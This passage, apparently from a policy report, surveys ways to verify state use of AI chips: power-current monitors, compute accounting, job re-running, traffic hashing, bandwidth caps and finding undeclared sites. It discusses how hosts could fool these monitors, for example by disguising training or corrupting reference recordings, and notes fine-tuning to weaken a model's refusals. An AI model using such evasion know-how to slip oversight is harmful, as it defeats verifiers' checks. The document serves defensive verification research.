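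A licensing system is also a security risk. If an attack or incompetence took the authority that issues renewals offline, hospitals and power companies could lose the use of their computers, as could any smugglers. Longer licences would reduce this risk but give cheats more time before their licences expire.

Petrie and colleagues, who support hardware controls, want the guarantee processor to be fully open source so that every government can check it for backdoors. Buyers would still have to confirm that the chip they received matched the published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Today's AI chips are mostly proprietary, so for now buyers have to rely on NVIDIA's word and their own tests.

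To prevent one country from using the off-switch as a weapon, Petrie and colleagues propose that several major states must approve any rule the chips enforce. They would also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A simpler option is verification without enforcement, which they argue gives states no coercive power they did not already have. This option addresses the risk of shut-off better than the risk of surveillance, since a state could still make its next sale depend on the reports. Shared control would require the United States to give up power it now holds alone, and Ansari found no detailed design for it.

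Baker and colleagues argue that reliable verification could let governments replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, which would let chip makers sell more. That offer was attractive to a Gulf state like the UAE in 2025, but the July 2026 rule has since removed much of the UAE's reason to accept it.

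## Checking declared workloads from outside the chip

Attestation depends on keys inside machines that the host controls, and a determined host may eventually obtain them. In another approach, the host declares which jobs its chips run, and a verifier checks the declaration with its own instruments, such as a probe around a power cable, a tap on a network link, or a second set of chips that repeats some of the work. Because these instruments sit outside the chip, the verifier can use them with existing hardware.

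Baker and colleagues distinguish three ways a declaration can mislead. The job that ran may differ from the one declared, a known site may have run extra jobs, or the host may own a site it has not declared. Probes and taps help with known sites, but finding a secret one takes different methods.

### Reading a chip's supply current

The current a chip draws changes many times a second, in a pattern that depends on the kind of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a verifier could use this pattern to check a declared workload. Kimpson clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small language model and some other jobs. Kimpson treated inference and idling as permitted and training as forbidden, and ran the training both openly and with five kinds of concealment.

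Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to recordings of only the permitted work. The model scores each five-second window of current by how unusual it is compared with those recordings, and flags any that score above a threshold. The verifier therefore doesn't have to guess in advance how a host might cheat.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing training, concealed or not. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows look suspicious. On the test day, the chip's declared inference contained 188 hidden episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

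The false-alarm figure is the weakest of these results. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarm in the remaining half hour of inference, but a test that short is consistent with a true rate of about six an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 chip-hours would mean about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 chips. A verifier could probably ignore most of them by responding only to alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run uses many chips, but nobody has tested this. Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models.

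An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran ordinary but undeclared scientific computing, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. A ministry under this system would have to declare its weather simulations and database searches as well as its AI, or explain each one afterwards.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The check is only as reliable as the recordings of permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the host's machines. Kimpson found that if inspectors forget to record a declared job, the monitor sounds an alarm almost constantly whenever that job runs, so they soon notice. But some faults raise the alarm threshold or train the model to accept forbidden work, and then the monitor gives no alarms at all. In one such test, it missed all 188 episodes of forbidden work and gave no alarm on declared work.

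To the verifier, that broken monitor looks the same as a working monitor at an honest site. Kimpson's main remedy is for the verifier to occasionally run a known training job and check whether the monitor flags it. In such a test, the working monitor flagged every window and the broken one flagged 0.17% of them. The test job has to resemble the training the verifier is worried about, because some faulty monitors still catch obvious training.

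The verifier must also make sure that nothing forbidden runs during the recording. One session isn't enough, because a short reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. Someone from outside therefore has to visit the site several times and watch the host run each kind of job it intends to declare.

### Teaching a classifier to recognise training

Other researchers train a classifier on labelled examples of training, inference and unrelated work, then apply it to new recordings. The verifier can collect the examples on its own machines, so the host has no reference recording to corrupt. However, the host may disguise a workload in a way that the classifier's developers did not foresee.

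Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a similar probe onto one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters built into NVIDIA chips instead of an external instrument. They read these counters, which include power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip.

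A verifier could also stay outside the server room and measure a whole building's power use. Training across many chips typically alternates about once a second between heavy computation and a lower-power phase in which the chips exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings and found that a meter sampling twice a second would be fast enough to detect it.

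| Study | Instrument | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | At least 99.9%, but without the disguise that gave the classifiers most trouble |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier | 48–88% of training detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
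| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Building's power meter, simulated | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% over a full day, with 0.1% false alarms |

These studies begin to fill the two gaps that Ansari noted in April 2026, on deliberate disguise and on false alarms from power monitoring. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguise slowed training by 28% to 69%. The disguise that worked best against the simulated building meter needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result in small-scale training. Someone hiding a large run would need more chips or much more time, and either would increase the chance of discovery.

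The counters and the external probes differ most in who could falsify the readings. On a ministry's own servers, the ministry's software reports the counter readings, so the ministry could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say that their method works against such a host only if new hardware protects the readings. Their results are more useful to a cloud provider monitoring a tenant. An external probe avoids this problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

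A building meter is the least intrusive of these instruments, but its results are the least certain because they come entirely from a model of data-centre power. Other equipment whose power draw follows a similar cycle would also trigger a detection.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

Recognising training is one use of a power reading. Another is to limit how much work the chips could have done in total, since every operation costs energy:

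energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead

The verifier can accurately measure how much energy was used, but it is harder to estimate how much the declared work should have needed, because the energy per operation depends on the precision of the arithmetic, the chip's voltage and even the numbers being multiplied. If a declared job could legitimately use anywhere from 80 to 100 kilowatt-hours, the verifier has to accept a reading of 100, and a host that completed the job with 80 could use the other 20 for undeclared work.

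Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could have done at full speed. The figure can exceed 100% because the chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind the host declared. This is a theoretical ceiling, but a schedule they constructed hid at least 41%. The meter becomes useful when the verifier has other information. If the verifier can repeat the declared work under known conditions, and the host accepts the tightest of the other restrictions they considered, the ceiling falls to 5.9%.

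### Re-running a sample of the jobs

To repeat declared work, the verifier needs the host's model, code and data, along with chips that both sides trust. For a training run, the host saves copies of the partly trained weights at intervals. The verifier picks two consecutive copies at random, repeats the training from the earlier one, and checks that the result is close to the later one. For inference, the verifier runs a random sample of old prompts through the declared model and compares the new answers with the original ones.

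A match between the recomputed and declared results shows that the declared job would produce the declared result. It doesn't fully establish that the host ran the job, because a host might fabricate convincing training records. Baker and colleagues list further tests that make this harder, such as requiring a random order for the training data, but they regard the defences as incomplete. Results from honest hosts also vary slightly with chip type and random hardware effects, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance.

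The work would take place in what Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and runs the machines, while the host guards the room, supervises the operators and controls what leaves. The verifier might leave with only a "pass" or "fail" result. No such facility exists for this purpose, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

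### Fingerprinting everything that goes in and out

A verifier who re-runs jobs from the host's records has to know that the records are genuine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes fixing the records as the data moves, using a device on every link between the chips and the outside world to hash all traffic in both directions. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the host would keep the data.

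Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The host has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that they produce the same hash and can then re-run the job. The odds work as they do for recalling randomly chosen chips. If the host has altered 0.1% of its records, the chance that 3,200 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%. The number of checks needed to detect a given fraction of altered records doesn't grow with traffic.

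The design also tries to protect the host. An optical splitter on the line to the verifier gives the host a copy of every bit that leaves, so the host can confirm that only correct hashes go out. The device also rewrites the parts of each network message where either side might hide information. It is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

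The hashes reveal a hidden job only when its results travel along a wire the device monitors. Someone must therefore watch the site for other cables, radios and people carrying drives. The proposal assumes a data centre that answers queries from outside customers, but an air-gapped ministry could put the device between its chips and its analysts' terminals, and an official could carry the hashes out. The ministry would then have to release whichever prompts the verifier picked, even if only to a sealed facility.

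### Limiting the links between groups of chips

A verifier can also make large-scale training impractical in advance, without looking at any data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Links inside a group would be fast, while links between groups could carry text but would be too slow for the updates that chips exchange during training.

This could work because text is much smaller than a model update, as a rough calculation shows. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so sending an update of that size once over a link of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chatbot service wraps each *token*, a word fragment that a language model reads or writes, in about 200 bytes of packaging. The same link could carry some 600,000 tokens a second,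 probably more than 128 chips would generate.

The limit has to be very strict, however, because newer training methods let each group work alone for a while and exchange updates only occasionally. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, found that the cap of 25 gigabits per second in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, would do little to hinder someone training across many sites.

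A single group of 128 H100s could still train a small model. At 40% utilisation, it would need more than sixty years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could fine-tune an existing model much faster, for example to weaken its refusals. The limit would not interfere with any kind of inference, which it is designed to allow.

### Adding up the chip-hours

A verifier can combine these checks through *compute accounting*. It adds up the compute used by the declared jobs that passed a check and compares the total with what the chips could have done.

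A site with 10,000 H100s has 10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the verified jobs account for 95% of these, 360,000 chip-hours remain, as much as 500 chips running all month. Parshall puts an H100's top speed at 989 trillion FLOP per second, so those hours could supply about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed, or 5 × 10²³ at the 40% utilisation assumed in earlier examples. The smaller figure is about half of one percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, so at that rate the host would need about 16 years to finish the run in secret.

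The same percentage gap matters more at a larger site. A 5% gap would be enough for the run in about 20 months at a site with 100,000 chips, and in about two months at a site with a million. A verifier responsible for the largest data centres would need a much smaller gap, or would have to add up the gaps over time and ask about them.

A 5% gap is optimistic. Chips fail, jobs crash and restart, and according to Baker and colleagues, chip utilisation can range from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the work. An honest but inefficient host may therefore be unable to explain all its chip-hours. The power measurements show how much the result depends on access. If the A100 figures carried over to this site, the best case of 5.9% would leave room for about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month. The 41% that Kimpson and colleagues managed to hide would leave room for 10²⁵, enough to reach 10²⁶ in under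 ten months. Compute accounting with a power meter alone is therefore weak evidence against a state, and it becomes good evidence only if the state also lets someone re-run its jobs.

### The same gap, used for inference

A gap that is negligible for training can be very large for running an existing model. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two FLOP per weight for each token it reads or writes, so with a trillion weights in use, 5 × 10²³ FLOP would cover 250 billion tokens. Inference often uses chips much less efficiently than training, so this estimate assumes only a tenth of that, or 25 billion. If reading and summarising the transcript of a ten-minute phone call takes 2,500 tokens, the unexplained 5% would be enough for ten million calls a month.

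Baker and colleagues limit most of their proposals to activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. They warn that smaller deployments could fall within the margin of error of sensors outside the chip, and they aren't sure whether a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous. They think that full access to the data, through features on the chip or taps on the network, might detect smaller deployments better.

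A host may not need to evade these checks to misuse its compute. If a ministry declares "inference with this model" and its intelligence service uses that model to pick out dissidents, the declaration is true. Measuring the supply current would presumably reveal no more about the purpose than a cloud provider's power data does, and re-running a prompt would confirm only that the declared model produced the declared output.

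The verifier could also test the sampled prompts for forbidden uses inside the sealed facility. Sampling is good at detecting cheating that affects many records but bad at detecting rare events. If one prompt in a million concerned a nerve agent, 3,200 random checks would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. A classifier could instead scan every prompt inside the facility, but this would amount to content monitoring.

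### Sites that nobody declared

All of this applies to sites the verifier knows about. To find others, Baker and colleagues suggest satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones that show waste heat. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so they also suggest checking suppliers' records, along with financial audits, news reports and social media. Inspectors can then visit suspicious sites. Baker and colleagues consider these methods only supplements, since a state could build underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory. However, hiding a site this way requires more contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

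Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, and a dangerous project may no longer need one conspicuous building now that training methods can link distant sites.

Parshall's study suggests that electricity use could also reveal many smaller sites. Performing 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100s, which would draw about 32 megawatts at a single site. Satellites can readily find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 6,000 H100s with their cooling. A site with 16 H100s, about the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered, draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and this demand hardly varies between day and night.

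Of 796 metered buildings that averaged 50 kilowatts or more, only 0.8% had such a steady load. Utilities have found hidden users of similar size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that they used about 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded. Chips hidden behind a large factory's meter would be harder to find, and someone would have to visit the site. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is comparable to the roughly 30,000 that OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, makes each year.

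Parshall studied private evaders in the United States, where the government could get data from utilities. A state hiding its own site may own the utility, and it could falsify the readings or generate its own power, a case the study leaves out. Foreign verifiers would still have satellite images, the records of suppliers in other countries, and spies.

Verifiers might also learn about false declarations from informants. A large AI project involves hundreds of people. Using published author lists, Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose that a host regularly send many of its employees to a nearby office that the verifier secures, so that a visit doesn't single anyone out. There, employees could see some of the host's declarations and privately report false ones. This would work better for a training project than for a small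 inference site that a dozen vetted officers could run. The number of people involved may also fall as AI does more of the engineering.

### What the host has to allow

Satellites, foreign suppliers and intelligence agencies don't need the host's permission. Almost everything else does.

| Method | What the host must allow | Likely objection at a secret site |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on each chip's power cable | Foreign devices in the racks and supervised recordings of every declared job | Inspectors see what kinds of work the site does |
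| Building power meter | One sealed device on the incoming supply | The readings show when the site is busy |
| Re-running jobs | Models, data and sampled prompts in a guarded facility | Secret material leaves the building |
| Traffic fingerprinting | Taps on every link, long-term storage of all traffic and release of samples | The verifier chooses which records the host must release |
| Bandwidth limits | A rewired network and inspection of the cabling | The site can no longer train large models |
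| Compute accounting | A complete list of jobs, plus a way to check them | The list describes the site's work |
| Grid readings | Data from the electricity company | They may expose other secret installations |
| Whistleblower visits | Private meetings between staff and the verifier | Staff may disclose more than the agreement covers |

A secret facility would probably accept bandwidth limits most easily. Scher and Thiergart point out that such limits require physical access and monitoring but no view of the code. A ministry that bought its chips to run a licensed model for its analysts does not plan to do large-scale training, so it would give up little. A building meter would probably be the next easiest to accept, particularly if the verifier reads it on site and takes away only a yes or no. On an air-gapped network, the monitor would have to store its alarms until someone collected them,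 so the delay would in practice be the time between visits rather than Kimpson's three seconds.

An intelligence service has good reason to object to a foreign probe that records its chips' current thousands of times a second. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals of this sort to recover the structure and weights of AI models. Others have reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a model handled each word. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, open design, that the host be allowed to take apart a random sample of the devices, and that the raw readings stay on the premises. Nuclear inspectors already work this way, reading instruments on site while the facility's owner supervises.

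Governments have accepted comparable intrusions when they got something in return. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though an enemy could have used the list for targeting, because each wanted the same information about the other. A ministry that buys American chips does not get to inspect American data centres. Its main reason to agree to checks would be to get the chips, and that reason weakens once they arrive.

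The meaning of a host's refusal depends on what the host has promised. Baker and colleagues suggest that parties to a treaty could treat a refusal as a violation in itself, as in nuclear non-proliferation practice. Without a treaty, a defence ministry that turns a verifier away has broken no rule, and it would probably do the same if it had nothing to hide.
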